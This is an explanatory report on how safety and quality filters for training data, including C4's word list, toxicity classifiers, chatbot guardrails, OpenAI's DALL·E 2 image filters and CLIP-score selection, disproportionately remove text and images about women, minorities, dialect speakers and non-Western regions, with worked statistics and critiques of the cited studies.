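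The African American English that remains in C4 is often a poor imitation. The readers found features of the dialect in some C4 texts, but thought 51% of these were unlikely to be written by a native speaker. Most of that 51% did not seem to be written by a person, and others came from companies' social media accounts trying to sound casual. About 12% of the documents classified as African American English shared long strings of words with hip hop lyrics, which differ from everyday speech. Adding more text of this sort would teach a model a distorted version of the dialect.

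The readers also judged 28.9% of the C4 texts with dialect features inappropriate for a language model to produce, and thought 24.5% reinforced stereotypes. Both shares were higher in the version of C4 filtered without the list, so the list removed some material that speakers of the dialect would rather leave out. But it missed respellings such as "fuk" and words censored with asterisks. The readers hardly agreed with one another about appropriateness, and they agreed about stereotypes no more than chance would predict, so these percentages depend heavily on who was asked.

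Deas and colleagues tested 16 more recent automated filters for language, toxicity and quality. They used web documents that the classifier rated as at least 80% likely to be African American English, and an equal number rated as white-aligned. Thirteen of the filters gave lower scores to the documents rated as African American English. However, these documents were also about a third shorter on average, and in C4 the readers had confirmed African American English in fewer than a third of the texts rated that highly. Some of the filters may have given lower scores because of lists of names or length.

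### Mentions of women and men

A word list can also remove text that people outside a group wrote about it. In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, a benchmark presented at the AI conference AAAI, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2026) applied seven filters to sentences from Common Crawl that name a person listed in Wikidata, an open database. They drew five samples of about 103,000 documents each and looked up each person's gender and origin in Wikidata.

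Filters for harmful text typically remove a small share of the mentions of any group, but the word list removed nearly twice as large a share for women as for men. It removed 4.2% of the mentions of Western women and 2.3% of those of Western men. For people of post-colonial origin, which includes minorities such as African Americans, the figures were 3% for women and 1.6% for men. Hatebase, a second list that concentrates on racist and misogynist terms, and three toxicity classifiers each removed less than 1% for every group.

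Sexual content accounts for some of that gap. Across the lists and toxicity classifiers, pornographic actor was the most common occupation among the Western women who were filtered out, though it was not among the five most common for Western women in the unfiltered text. The men who were filtered out had much the same occupations as men in general. The five most frequent matches with the word list were "dick" (also a man's name), "sex", "porn", "ass" and "nude". Hatebase's most frequent matches included "married to".

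Quality filters did the opposite. One trained to prefer pages linked from Reddit removed 44.6% of mentions of Western men and 33.1% of mentions of Western women. It could not replace a safety filter, however, because it kept 69.3% of the sentences that the word lists and toxicity classifiers had flagged. A filter trained on Wikipedia kept about 90% of those sentences.

Stranisci and Hardmeier also read 55 technical reports on language models and datasets to see how developers remove harmful text. They found that recent reports tend to describe this filtering less fully than earlier ones. Ten of the models in their survey, including GPT-4 and early versions of Claude, had no description of it.

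### Four filters and three guardrails

In June 2026, a team that included both researchers published a larger audit, *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026). The team ran four pretraining filters over sentences from Common Crawl: the word list, Hatebase, the toxicity classifier used for the Dolma dataset, and HateBERT, a model trained on posts from banned Reddit communities. They also ran three guardrails over the same sentences. Guardrails are models that check what goes into or comes out of a chatbot while people are using it. The three were Meta's Llama Guard, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard, and MD-Judge, which came from an academic project.

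The team searched 102,727 English documents and found 70,925 sentences that mention a gender, 47,031 that it could classify as about transgender or cisgender (not transgender) people, and 9,975 that mention a region of the world. The table gives the percentage of sentences that each system flagged.

| Sentences mentioning | Word list | Hatebase | Dolma | HateBERT | Llama Guard | MD-Judge | Qwen3Guard |
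|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cisgender people | 48.5 | 5.7 | 23.0 | 0.1 | 21.5 | 33.0 | 43.6 |
| Transgender people | 76.8 | 3.5 | 20.5 | 0.1 | 38.1 | 48.1 | 68.3 |
| Men | 47.3 | 6.0 | 23.5 | 0.1 | 19.4 | 31.3 | 42.1 |
| Women | 61.4 | 6.0 | 25.5 | 0.2 | 30.1 | 43.3 | 56.5 |
| Central America | 99.3 | 0.2 | 8.1 | 0.4 | 95.9 | 65.9 | 98.7 |

The word list and all three guardrails flagged sentences about transgender people roughly 1.5 to 1.8 times as often as sentences about cisgender people. They also flagged sentences about women more often than sentences about men. Hatebase flagged sentences about transgender people less often, because the slurs it lists target other groups.

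These percentages are far above the 2 to 4% in the AAAI benchmark because, according to the team's description, they cover only sentences that at least one filter had already flagged. That makes the word list's figures hard to interpret. Suppose the list flags 300 of every 10,000 sentences about each of two groups, A and B. If the other filters flag another 300 about A but only 100 about B, the list will account for 50% of A's flagged sentences and 75% of B's, even though it flags both groups at the same rate.

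The rates don't quite fit the description either. If every sentence had been flagged by at least one of the four filters, the filters' rates for any group would add up to at least 100%, but for men they add up to 76.9%. The rates may therefore come from a different set of sentences, and it would be wrong to read them as the share of text about a group that a filter removes from the web. The AAAI benchmark, which counted all mentions, supports the result for women. It did not cover transgender people separately, so the result for them lacks that support.

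The figures for Central America need even more caution, because the audit does not report how many sentences they are based on or how many pages those sentences came from. Hatebase flagged 0.2% of the sentences and HateBERT 0.4%, and the smallest total that fits both rounded percentages is 445. That is a reasonable number of sentences, but hundreds of them could come from a handful of pages. The audit's confidence intervals for these rates treat each sentence as independent, so they would be just as narrow if a few advertising sites had supplied most of the sample.

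The differences between the filters suggest that the sentences about Central America came largely from pornography or escort advertisements. A list made up largely of sexual words flagged almost all of them, while the two filters aimed at hate speech flagged almost none. Across other regions, the word list didn't consistently flag poorer ones more often. It flagged 70% of sentences about Australia and New Zealand and 43.4% of those about Southern Asia. A count of pages per region would show whether the Central American figure reflects a bias against the region or the contents of a few websites.

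### Two annotators and 500 sentences

The audit also compared these decisions with human judgments. Two linguistics undergraduates, a man and a woman, read 500 of the sentences and said whether they would remove each one. They would have kept 88.5% of the sentences the filters had flagged and 91.3% of those the guardrails had flagged.

They wanted to keep 76 sentences because they considered them useful information. One of these, which the Dolma classifier had flagged, described how doctors scrape a wart to examine it. They wanted to keep another 54 for expressing a political view. Among the sentences they would have removed, the largest group, 41, treated sex workers as merchandise.

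The 88.5% does not apply to flagged text in general, because the team deliberately chose more sentences on which filters and guardrails disagreed. Suppose annotators would keep 95% of these disputed sentences and 60% of the rest. In a sample that is 80% disputed, they would keep 88%. If only 30% of flagged sentences on the web are disputed, they would keep about 70% of all flagged sentences. The true figure could be well below 88.5%, and the filters would still be removing a lot of acceptable text.

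The two students also differed with each other. They gave the same answer for 85% of the sentences, but since both usually voted to keep, they would often have agreed by accident. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by comparing the observed agreement, p, with the agreement expected by chance, c:

κ = (p − c) / (1 − c)

Kappa is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. The students' kappa was 0.46, which is moderate and implies that they would have agreed on about 72% of sentences by chance. If both voted to remove equally often, each would have removed about one sentence in six, and they would have agreed on only about four in ten of the sentences that either wanted to remove. A different pair might have used a different threshold for removal. The team calls the annotation a first pass, sufficient to show that people often disagree with the systems but not how opinions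 vary between groups.

Filters that remove too much can also miss harmful text. All four filters passed an advertisement for sex shows on webcam that one student would have removed as objectifying. Among 257,210 sentences that no filter had flagged, each guardrail marked between 3,921 and 10,800 as unsafe. Many of those concerned privacy, copyright or politics, which none of the filters was built to detect, but MD-Judge also put 2,948 sentences in its category for toxicity and harmful representation. Not all of these are real failures, since the students often overruled the guardrails, but toxic text does get past the list. Longpre and colleagues cite an analysis by Luccioni and Viviano that found a significant amount of hate speech and sexually explicit material in C4 after filtering.

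### Less toxic output

The main argument for such filters is that they work. Longpre and colleagues tested the word list by training models with 1.5 billion parameters on C4 with and without the list's filtering. They gave the models prompts likely to draw out insults, obscenities or attacks on social groups, and scored the replies with Perspective API, a widely used toxicity classifier from Google's sister company Jigsaw. They also measured how well each model could learn to recognise toxic text. For comparison, they trained models on versions of C4 that excluded every document Perspective API scored above a given cut-off.

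| Filter applied to C4 | Data kept | Toxic output | Recognising toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | baseline | baseline |
| Word list | 78.6% | −25.6% | −1.8% |
| Classifier, cut-off 0.7 | 85.8% | −23.8% | −1.6% |
| Classifier, cut-off 0.5 | 75.8% | −35.0% | −1.8% |

The word list reduced toxic output by about a quarter. The classifier reduced it nearly as much while removing a third less data, which suggests that much of what the list removes does little to make a model toxic. The comparison favours the classifier somewhat, because the team used the same software to filter the data and score the results.

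Toxicity filtering also has drawbacks. A cut-off of 0.5 lowered the models' scores on question-answering tests by 2% on average, perhaps only because they were trained on less text. Models trained on little abusive text are also worse at recognising it, which matters to companies that use language models to moderate comments. The model that recognised toxicity best was trained on C4 with the *least* toxic documents removed, but it also produced 15.6% more toxic output than the baseline. Filtering for quality increased toxic output too, which is consistent with the AAAI finding that quality filters keep most of the text that safety filters flag.

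### Lost dialects and subjects

The word list had a small effect on T5, the Google model for which C4 was built. According to Dodge and colleagues, the developers derived T5's token vocabulary from the cleaned text, where "sex" never occurs, so the model has to process the word as "s" followed by "ex". It is harder to say whether the list made models worse at African American English. Longpre and colleagues trained models with and without the list but did not test them on dialects.

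The closest evidence comes from a DeepMind paper, *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (Welbl, Glaese and colleagues, 2021). The researchers trained models with 1.4 billion parameters from scratch on C4, which Google had already filtered with the word list. They trained one model on all of C4 and others on versions filtered further with Perspective API at three levels of strictness. The strictest filter kept 22% of the documents. In 25 attempts at each harmless prompt, the model trained on all of C4 produced at least one toxic continuation for 44% of the prompts, and the model trained on the most strictly filtered version did so for 17%.

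The team then measured how well the models predicted text by and about different groups, using loss, which is lower when a model gives the actual next token a higher probability. Even without extra filtering, the loss was 5.53 on tweets in African American English and 4.77 on tweets in white-aligned English. These losses are equivalent to choosing among about 252 equally likely tokens (e^5.53) for the first set and 118 (e^4.77) for the second. Filtering raised the loss on both sets of tweets, but more on those in African American English.

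Filtering also made the model worse at predicting text about certain groups. The unfiltered model predicted Wikipedia sentences about female and male actors almost equally well, with losses of 3.414 and 3.412, but after filtering it did worse on those about women than on those about men. Among sentences about ethnic groups, those on Hispanic Americans had the lowest loss before filtering and the largest increase after it. A filter can therefore create a bias that the model did not have before. Stricter filtering also left less text to train on, which would be expected to reduce accuracy everywhere, but that does not explain why accuracy fell more for some groups.

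Many people would now consider a model of that size very small, and the loss is weak evidence of whether a user would notice. When people rated the models' continuations of the tweets, they found similar levels of toxicity for the two dialects, although Perspective API had given higher toxicity scores for African American English. That classifier often makes mistakes on text about minorities, partly because of how people labelled the comments it was trained on. The word "gay" appeared in 30.2% of the most strictly filtered model's continuations that the classifier scored as toxic.

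Longpre and colleagues suggest that developers put less effort into keeping toxic text out of pretraining and instead curb toxic output afterwards. Early methods for curbing toxic output had a similar bias. *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (Xu, Pathak and colleagues, 2021) applied four of them to GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model. One method fine-tunes the model on harmless comments, two steer it away from toxic words as it writes, and the last generates ten answers and keeps the least toxic.

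The team measured the effect in perplexity, the number of equally likely tokens that would leave the model just as unsure. One steering method multiplied the model's perplexity by 2.1 on harmless tweets in white-aligned English and by 4.3 on harmless tweets that mention a minority. The team could vary the strength of the other method. Before steering, GPT-2's perplexity on African American English was about three times its perplexity on white-aligned English, and at the strongest settings the ratio was nearly 400.

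Human judges read continuations of 100 tweets, half in each dialect, and found the treated models' writing worse than the original GPT-2's, especially when the tweet was in African American English. The treated models all tended to change the subject when continuing those tweets. All four methods used the same collection of online comments to determine what counts as toxic, and the people who labelled those comments had too often marked African American English and mentions of minorities as toxic.

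## OpenAI's removal of sexual and violent images before training DALL·E 2

DALL·E 2, which OpenAI announced in 2022, generates images from written prompts. It was trained on hundreds of millions of captioned pictures from the internet. OpenAI first removed sexual and violent pictures so that the model would not produce similar ones. To test the filters, OpenAI trained two models with the same settings, one on the filtered data and one on the unfiltered data, and described the results in a blog post. Few developers have published such a comparison, which shows how a filter affects a model's output as well as its data.

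### Filters tuned to remove too much

OpenAI trained its own classifiers for graphic violence and sexual content. They used only the image as input, unlike filters that score how well an image matches its caption. For each category, the team wrote a definition, collected a few hundred positive and negative examples, and trained an initial classifier. The team then used active learning, which uses the current classifier to help choose the images people label next.

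To reduce false alarms, the team set the classifier's cut-off so low that it flagged nearly every sexual or violent image along with many harmless ones, and had people label the flagged images. Most were harmless, so the classifier learned from the labels what to leave alone, and the labellers saw less disturbing material. This method could not find the sexual or violent images that the classifier missed, so the team also trained hundreds of versions of the classifier on different parts of the labelled data and noted which such images they tended to miss. It then searched the unlabelled images for similar ones and had people label those too.

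In choosing the final cut-off, OpenAI had to weigh missing explicit images against removing harmless ones. Suppose a million images include 10,000 explicit ones. With a high cut-off, a classifier might remove 8,000 images, of which 7,500 are explicit, and miss the other 2,500. With a low cut-off, it might remove 50,000 and miss only 100 explicit ones. OpenAI preferred to remove too much, because it is easier to teach a model something new later than to make it forget what it has learned. Its filters removed roughly 5% of the dataset, and most of the removed images did not violate its content policy.

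The labellers judged whether individual images were sexual or violent, which would not show whether the classifiers wrongly flagged images of one sex more often. OpenAI had also tried to keep bias out of the classifiers while collecting and validating their data. A reviewer looking through the remaining 95% of the images would have seen plenty of ordinary pictures of both women and men.

### The prompt "a ceo"

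OpenAI ran the comparison on GLIDE, an earlier image model, instead of DALL·E 2. As intended, the model trained on filtered data generally produced less explicit and graphic content. But for the prompt "a ceo", the unfiltered model produced more men than women, and the filtered model produced almost only men. OpenAI did not publish the number of images or the exact shares.

The team then checked the whole dataset by counting a few words in the captions, such as "parent", "woman" and "kid", before and after filtering. The filters had reduced the frequency of "woman" by 14% and "man" by 6%. The count took a few minutes, but the team did it only after the model's pictures had made it suspicious.

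These reductions seem too small to explain the pictures. Suppose women appear in 30 of every 100 images of CEOs. If a filter removes 14% of the women and 6% of the men, 25.8 women and 65.8 men remain, so the share of women falls only from 30% to 28%. A model that copied those proportions would still draw many female CEOs. Perhaps the filters removed far more of the images that taught the model what a CEO looks like, or perhaps the model exaggerated a small change in its data. With a small number of pictures, chance could also have contributed.

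### Sexualised pictures and biased classifiers

OpenAI suggested two reasons why its filters removed more pictures of women. Even if women and men are equally common in the original data, the pictures of women may be sexualised more often, in which case a perfectly accurate filter would still remove more of them. The classifiers may also wrongly flag harmless pictures of women because of how the team built the classifiers or defined the categories, and a better classifier would solve only this second problem.

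OpenAI's dataset is not public, but research on other collections makes both explanations plausible. In *Multimodal datasets* (2021), Birhane, Prabhu and Kahembwe found explicit material in LAION-400M, an open set of 400 million captioned images, and judged the dataset's built-in label for such images unreliable. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023), a safety report on the next model, cites earlier research that found more sexualised imagery of women in some public datasets.

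*Auditing Image-based NSFW Classifiers for Content Filtering* (Leu, Nakashima and Garcia, 2024) provides evidence of classifier bias. The researchers tested three classifiers for "not safe for work" images on pictures they considered harmless. One set came from Google's Conceptual Captions, a collection of web images, and the other from Microsoft's COCO, which is often used to train captioning models. The table gives the percentage of pictures each classifier wrongly flagged.

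| Classifier | Women, Google set | Men, Google set | Women, COCO | Men, COCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network trained on scraped images | 1.2 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Classifier supplied with LAION-5B | 18.5 | 0.7 | 5.1 | 0.8 |
| Stable Diffusion's safety checker | 5.5 | 4.1 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

Pictures of women made up 36% of the Google set. Filtering with the classifier supplied with LAION-5B, a larger successor to LAION-400M, would reduce that to about 32% without removing any explicit images. The classifier seemed to rely mainly on faces. In one picture it relied mostly on a woman's face, although a man beside her was showing much more skin. It flagged only one picture in a separate set of 11,685 without people. The researchers did not measure how much explicit material the classifiers miss.

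Stability AI probably used the same classifier to remove adult content from the training data for version 2 of its Stable Diffusion model. According to the company's *Stable Diffusion v2.1 and DreamStudio Updates 7-Dec 22* (2022), the filter "dramatically cut down on the number of people in the dataset". After users complained, the company made the filter less strict.

Newer classifiers differ in the direction of their gender bias. In *Architecture Matters*, Zawadzka and Głomb (2026) tested moderation systems, including models that explain their decisions in words, on the annotated part of the Google collection. Two models were stricter with pictures of men, and two removed more pictures of women, so developers have to measure the bias of the particular filter they use.

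OpenAI's violence filter may also have removed a disproportionate share of images of men. Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025), in *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, used software to label the apparent sex of about 200 million people in that dataset. Men's share of the images with crime-related captions was 57% higher than their share overall. OpenAI did not report the effects of its violence and sexual-content filters separately, but if the violence filter removed mostly images of men, the sexual-content filter must have removed images of women more disproportionately than the combined figures suggest.

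### Does the model exaggerate its data?

Researchers call it bias amplification when a model's output leans further than its training data. Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, measured it for Stable Diffusion, whose training data is public. They compared the percentage of women in generated images, G, with the percentage in training images, T, and calculated how much further G was from an even split:

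amplification = |G − 50| − |T − 50|

If 25% of the engineers in the training images are women but only 10% of those in the generated images are, the amplification is 15 percentage points. The team calculated this for 62 occupations, using 500 generated images for each of four prompts. It left out occupations where the training data leaned toward one gender and the model toward the other. At first the model seemed to amplify bias by an average of 12.57 points.

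Much of this came from comparing prompts with the wrong captions. People often mention a person's sex when it is unexpected, so 68% of the training captions for female mechanics mentioned it, compared with 30% of those for male mechanics. A prompt such as "A photo of the face of a mechanic" mentions neither sex, so it is fairer to compare its results with training images whose captions don't mention sex either.

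In the researchers' example, women made up 40% of the engineers in training images whose captions mentioned the engineer's sex, but only 10% in images whose captions did not. If the two kinds of caption are equally common, women make up 25% of the engineers overall. Compared with that figure, a model that draws 10% women in response to a neutral prompt seems to exaggerate the bias, but it exactly matches the training images with neutral captions.

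| Training captions compared with the prompts | Average amplification (points) |
|---|---|
| Random captions naming the occupation | 12.57 |
| Only those that do not mention sex | 8.66 |
| The 500 most similar to the prompt | 6.76 |
| Both restrictions combined | 4.35 |
| The captions themselves used as prompts | 0.68 |

The last figure makes the model look better than it is, because many captions say whether the person is a man or a woman and the model nearly always follows them. For captions that don't, amplification was 2.05 points, though even these can contain hints about gender, such as a description of clothing. With both restrictions and the original prompts, some amplification remained unexplained, and for two of the four prompts it was too large to attribute to chance. The prompt's wording also had a strong effect. "A portrait photo of an attorney" mostly produced men, while "A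 photo of an attorney at work" mostly produced women.

This criticism does not overturn OpenAI's result, because both models received the same prompt. A mismatch between captions and prompts could help explain why both drew mostly men, but it can't by itself explain why the filtered model drew even fewer women. The criticism does reveal a weakness in OpenAI's word count. A caption such as "CEO opens new factory" contains neither "woman" nor "man", so the count doesn't show how many women the filters removed from the images most relevant to the prompt.

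Girrbach and colleagues compared training data with model outputs across more than 2,000 social categories, such as "sailor" and "homeowner". For two early versions of Stable Diffusion, the share of women in LAION-400M images with a given word in the caption accounted for about 64% of the variation in the share of women in the images the models generated for that word. The researchers attributed the rest to indirect associations in the data, nonlinear effects, or amplification by the models. The models had also been trained on parts of LAION-5B instead of LAION-400M, which may have weakened the match.

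However, a close statistical relationship does not rule out amplification. If a model doubled every lean in its data, a straight line would still predict its output perfectly. The 64% figure shows that the data predicts well which categories will lean male or female, but not whether the model's lean is larger than the data's.

Exaggeration can also arise after training. Stable Diffusion and GLIDE are diffusion models, which make an image by removing random noise step by step. A user can change the number of steps, the amount of fresh noise added along the way, and how closely the image follows the prompt. Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues (2025) found in *How I Met Your Bias* that these settings can raise or lower bias without changing the trained model. Before their experiments, they suspected that following the prompt more closely would push a model's images towards the most typical members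 of a group. If GLIDE behaves this way, a small loss of women from its data could have produced a much larger change in its pictures of CEOs. Repeating OpenAI's comparison at several settings would test this.

### Making the remaining images count for more

OpenAI kept its filters but gave the remaining images different weights in training. An image with a weight of 2 has the same effect as two copies. Suppose a dataset has 100 images of women and 100 of men, and the filters leave 86 of the women and 94 of the men, in line with the word counts. Weights of 100/86 (about 1.16) for the images of women and 100/94 (about 1.06) for those of men would restore the balance.

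That calculation requires someone to know which group to correct and which images show it. OpenAI avoided both problems by training another classifier to guess whether an image came from the unfiltered or the filtered dataset. It drew examples from each with equal probability and calculated each image's weight from the classifier's estimate:

weight = P(unfiltered) / P(filtered)

If the classifier gives an image an 80% probability of coming from the unfiltered set, the weight is 0.8/0.2 = 4. Images of a kind that the filters often remove get high weights, even if no one has thought of them as a group.

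In the example, women make up 50% of the unfiltered set and 86/180, or 47.8%, of the filtered set. For an image of a woman, P(unfiltered) is therefore 50/(50 + 47.8), or 0.511.

| | Before | After | Share after | P(unfiltered) | Weight | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 100 | 86 | 47.8% | 0.511 | 1.05 | 90 |
| Men | 100 | 94 | 52.2% | 0.489 | 0.96 | 90 |

These weights are lower than 1.16 and 1.06 because they keep the total at 180 images instead of restoring it to 200. Their ratio is the same, so they restore the same balance.

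The method works only if the classifier is fairly crude. Images that survive the filters are in both datasets, so a classifier that reproduced the filters' decisions exactly would give them all the same weight and correct nothing. OpenAI therefore used a simple classifier built on a small version of CLIP, its model for relating images to text. This classifier can recognise broad kinds of image that the filters affect but cannot reliably predict whether they removed a particular image.

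OpenAI then fine-tuned its filtered model using the weights. The model's output on the biased examples found earlier became much more like that of the unfiltered model. When the team repeated the word count with weighted captions, the frequencies of "woman" and "man" were each within about 1% of their original values. Most of the other words the team checked had also moved closer to their original frequencies. OpenAI gave no new figures for the pictures of CEOs.

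Reweighting the filtered images restores the balance of the original dataset, including its biases. The unfiltered model already drew more male than female CEOs, and OpenAI considered correcting that a separate and harder problem. Reweighting also cannot bring back images that the filter removed. If a filter removed every picture of a female swimmer, giving more weight to portraits of women could restore the frequency of "woman", but the model might still draw only male swimmers.

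OpenAI also removed almost a quarter of the dataset because the images were near-duplicates. This was about five times as much data as the safety filters removed. OpenAI asked people to compare the output of models trained with and without the duplicates, and they slightly preferred the model trained without them, but it did not report a word count for this step.

### DALL·E 3 and later models

For DALL·E 3, OpenAI loosened its broad filters for sexual and violent images and added narrower ones for categories such as graphic sexual content and hateful imagery. OpenAI said this increased the training data and reduced the model's bias against producing images of women, but did not say by how much.

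Such a claim is hard to check, as two analyses of DALL·E 3's output show. In an early trial, the people in its images were mostly white, young and female. Yet OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (2025), published with the company's next image generator, reported that 86% of the people DALL·E 3 drew were men when the prompts asked for a single person, such as "a doctor" or "a happy person". The trial analysed users' own requests, so different prompts may explain much of the difference.

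ChatGPT also rewrites users' prompts before passing them to DALL·E 3. After the trial, OpenAI adjusted the rewriting so that prompts describe more diverse people. The images therefore reflect the rewritten prompts as well as the training data, and counting the people in them cannot isolate the effect of the filters.

Men made up 79% of the people that GPT-4o's image generator depicted for the single-person prompts. For 46% of prompts, it produced both men and women in 20 attempts, up from 35% with DALL·E 3. OpenAI planned to improve these results by adding more diverse examples in later training. The *GPT-4o System Card* confirms that OpenAI filtered its image data for graphic sexual material, as it had for earlier models, but the addendum does not report how filtering affected the representation of women and men.

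OpenAI has disclosed even less about its 2026 models. The *System Card* (2026) for ChatGPT Images 2.0, released in April, covers neither training data nor demographic bias. The *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026), from September, mentions safety classifiers that "help prevent or reduce the use of harmful or sensitive content" in training. It does not report how much the classifiers removed, whom the removed images showed, or any results on demographic bias. The effort required is unlikely to be the obstacle, since OpenAI's word count in 2022 took only minutes.

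## Choosing image and caption pairs by a model's score

Image models usually learn from captions taken from alt text, which website owners write for people who cannot see a picture. Many of these captions are useless. *Who's in and who's out?* (Hong, Kohno and colleagues, 2024) cites a survey of a million popular home pages in which 22.1% of images had no alt text. Of the rest, 10.9% had uninformative text, such as "blank". Developers therefore often use OpenAI's CLIP model to score how well each caption fits its image, and keep only the highest-scoring pairs. Hong and colleagues audited this filter to find out whose images it removes.

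### How CLIP scores a pair

CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, turns an image into one list of numbers and a caption into another. OpenAI trained it on 400 million images with English captions, so that matching pairs would get similar lists and mismatched pairs would not. The score is the cosine similarity of the two lists, x and y:

score = (x · y) / (|x| |y|)

The top of the fraction is the sum of the products of matching numbers in the two lists. Dividing by the bottom corrects for the size of the numbers. If an image has the list (3, 4), a caption with the list (4, 3) scores (12 + 12)/(5 × 5) = 0.96, and one with (4, −3) scores 0. Real lists contain hundreds of numbers, and even good matches score much lower than 0.96. The cut-off for LAION-400M was 0.3.

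*DataComp* (Gadre, Ilharco and colleagues, 2023) is a contest in which participants get the same pool of image and caption pairs and the same training code, and try to select the subset that produces the best model. The largest pool, CommonPool, contains 12.8 billion pairs from Common Crawl, after the team removed unsafe material and near-copies of test images. One of the team's own filters keeps the 30% of pairs with the highest CLIP scores, which means a cut-off of 0.243 for one version of CLIP.

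CLIP may give an accurate caption a low score simply because its training data had few similar pairs. This bias is hard for reviewers to detect because the rule doesn't refer to any group and each rejected pair looks like a poor match. For example, a reviewer who doesn't know the word "kenkey" might well reject a photo of the Ghanaian dish with that caption. Reading the accepted pairs wouldn't reveal the bias either, since most of their captions fit.

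### From one web sample to the next

A CLIP filter thus passes the make-up of one web sample on to the next. Hong and colleagues think it may select data that resembles CLIP's own training set, but outsiders cannot check this because OpenAI has not released it. Researchers have trained new versions of CLIP on the selected pairs. If someone then uses one of these versions as a filter, it may give even lower scores to the kinds of pairs it rarely saw in training.

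The score also seems to favour typical examples. *Post-Generation Curation of Synthetic Images via Homogeneous-Heterogeneous Splitting* (2026) reports a test on artificial images of everyday categories such as animals and vehicles. The images with high CLIP scores were consistently closer to a set of typical examples than to a set of varied ones.

One way to avoid inheriting OpenAI's choices is to not use a ready-made filter. *Data Selection Through Iterative Self-Filtering for Vision-Language Settings* (2026) describes a CLIP model that selects its own data as it trains. The pairs it selects early could still affect what it learns later.

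### Languages and regions

Hong and colleagues applied the 0.243 cut-off to a version of CommonPool with 12.8 million pairs and were left with 3.84 million. The pool does not record who is in a picture or who wrote its caption, so they inferred this in several ways. They then compared pass rates, the percentage of each group's pairs that the filter kept.

English captions passed more often than captions in other languages. In a sample of 100,000 captions, software identified 35.5% as English, and 48% of those passed. The overall pass rate was 30%, which implies that about 20% of the other captions passed and that English made up about 57% of the captions kept. *Multilingual Diversity Improves Vision-Language Representations* (2024) likewise estimates that English accounts for a third of the pairs in a random crawl but a majority in DataComp and LAION-5B. After English, Western European languages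 such as Spanish and Dutch had the highest pass rates.

The team also looked at the country endings of web addresses and the location of web servers. Pairs from Western countries generally passed more often. When the team looked only at English captions, the gap narrowed and some non-Western countries had high pass rates, but many still had low ones. Language therefore explains part of the regional bias. Server location is a rough guide to where a website comes from, since a Kenyan website may use a data centre in Ireland.

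The finished datasets are skewed in the same direction. Girrbach and colleagues searched the captions of LAION-400M for country names and found that English-speaking and industrialised countries dominated. This count doesn't show how much of the skew came from the filter and how much was already on the web. It may also overstate how well other countries are represented, because web images from African countries often reflect Western perspectives rather than local ones (*Where Do Images Come From?*, 2026).

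### Women, men and sexual minorities

To study groups of people, Hong and colleagues first searched the captions for the identity words that Dodge and colleagues had used on C4. They left out "black" and "white", which mostly described clothes. Captions with words such as "gay", "lesbian" and "transgender" passed less often than captions with other identity words. Captions that mentioned women passed 61% of the time, about twice the overall rate, probably in part because the search words were English.

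The filter also seemed to favour stereotypes. Captions containing "technology" or "career" passed more often if they mentioned men, and captions containing "queen" or "valentines" passed more often if they mentioned women. But the team picked out the words with the largest differences, and some words may have appeared in little more than 100 captions, so a few of these differences could be due to chance.

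The result for women was different in the images. The team ran Amazon's face analysis software, Rekognition, on 100,000 images and kept the roughly 11,000 in which it found exactly one face. As a check, they used CLIP to compare each face with photos of 597 people who had stated their own gender and race, and assigned it to the group of the most similar faces.

| Method | Men per 100 women before the filter | After the filter |
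|---|---|---|
| Rekognition | 142 | 164 |
| Similar faces according to CLIP | 126 | 139 |

Women's share fell from 41% to 38% according to Rekognition's labels. Hong and colleagues call this "exclusion amplification", because the filter removed a larger share of a group that was already smaller. The second method gave pass rates of 25% for women and 28% for men, a gap that chance would produce about one time in 40. Among people who appeared to be under 20, however, girls and young women were more common than boys and young men and passed more often, while the reverse was true at older ages.

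The pattern did not hold for race. Two-thirds of the faces were labelled white, but they passed less often than faces labelled Latino or Black. Faces labelled Asian had the lowest pass rate.

### Errors in inferred identity

These labels are software's guesses based on a face and may not match the person's identity. Rekognition's only gender labels are "male" and "female", and earlier research found that such software makes more mistakes on some groups than on others. The second method uses CLIP, the model being audited, so its labels are better evidence of CLIP's associations than of people's identities. It identified race correctly in only 65% of test photos of Latina women, so the results for race are especially doubtful.

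Random mistakes would make a gap look smaller. Suppose the filter keeps 20% of women's images and 30% of men's, the two groups are equally large, and the software mislabels one person in ten. The measured rates will be 21% and 29%. Systematic mistakes are harder to correct for. If the software labels short-haired women as men, the audit will understate the bias against women when the filter often rejects these women's pictures, and overstate it when the filter usually keeps them.

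The two methods agreed on gender for 95.4% of the faces for which the second method's confidence was highest. This is evidence against careless errors, but both methods infer gender only from appearance. Even perfect labels would not show that CLIP scored an image lower because it showed a woman. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that some groups' pictures may simply come from websites with better alt text.

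### Scoring images for beauty

Developers may apply a second score after CLIP's. The LAION-Aesthetics Predictor rates how attractive an image is, and Stability AI trained the earliest versions of Stable Diffusion on images selected with it. *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (Taylor, Agnew and colleagues, 2026) examined about 1.2 billion images that scored at least 4.5. A common stricter cut-off of 6.5 leaves about 625,000. Among these, captions mentioning women were overrepresented, and captions mentioning men or LGBTQ+ people were underrepresented. The word "lesbian" or its plural appeared in 20 of the captions and "non-binary" in none.

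The team also scored works of art. The predictor gave 6.5 or more to 168 of 170 paintings by Antoine Blanchard, but to only one of 762 by Picasso. No item from the Metropolitan Museum in New York's departments of Egyptian art, Islamic art, or African, ancient American and Oceanian art reached that score. This may be partly because the predictor scores flat, realistic pictures higher than photos of objects. The ratings used to train it came mainly from English-speaking photographers and Western AI enthusiasts.

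### Stock photos and explicit text

Some of the material that passed the CLIP filter was for sale. Of the website categories Hong and colleagues examined, stock photo sites had the highest pass rate, 20 percentage points above the next. A site that sells worksheets made by teachers also had a high pass rate, and The New York Times was well above average. Businesses that sell pictures have good reason to describe them accurately, which would raise the pictures' scores. The audit did not determine whether any use of the images was unlawful.

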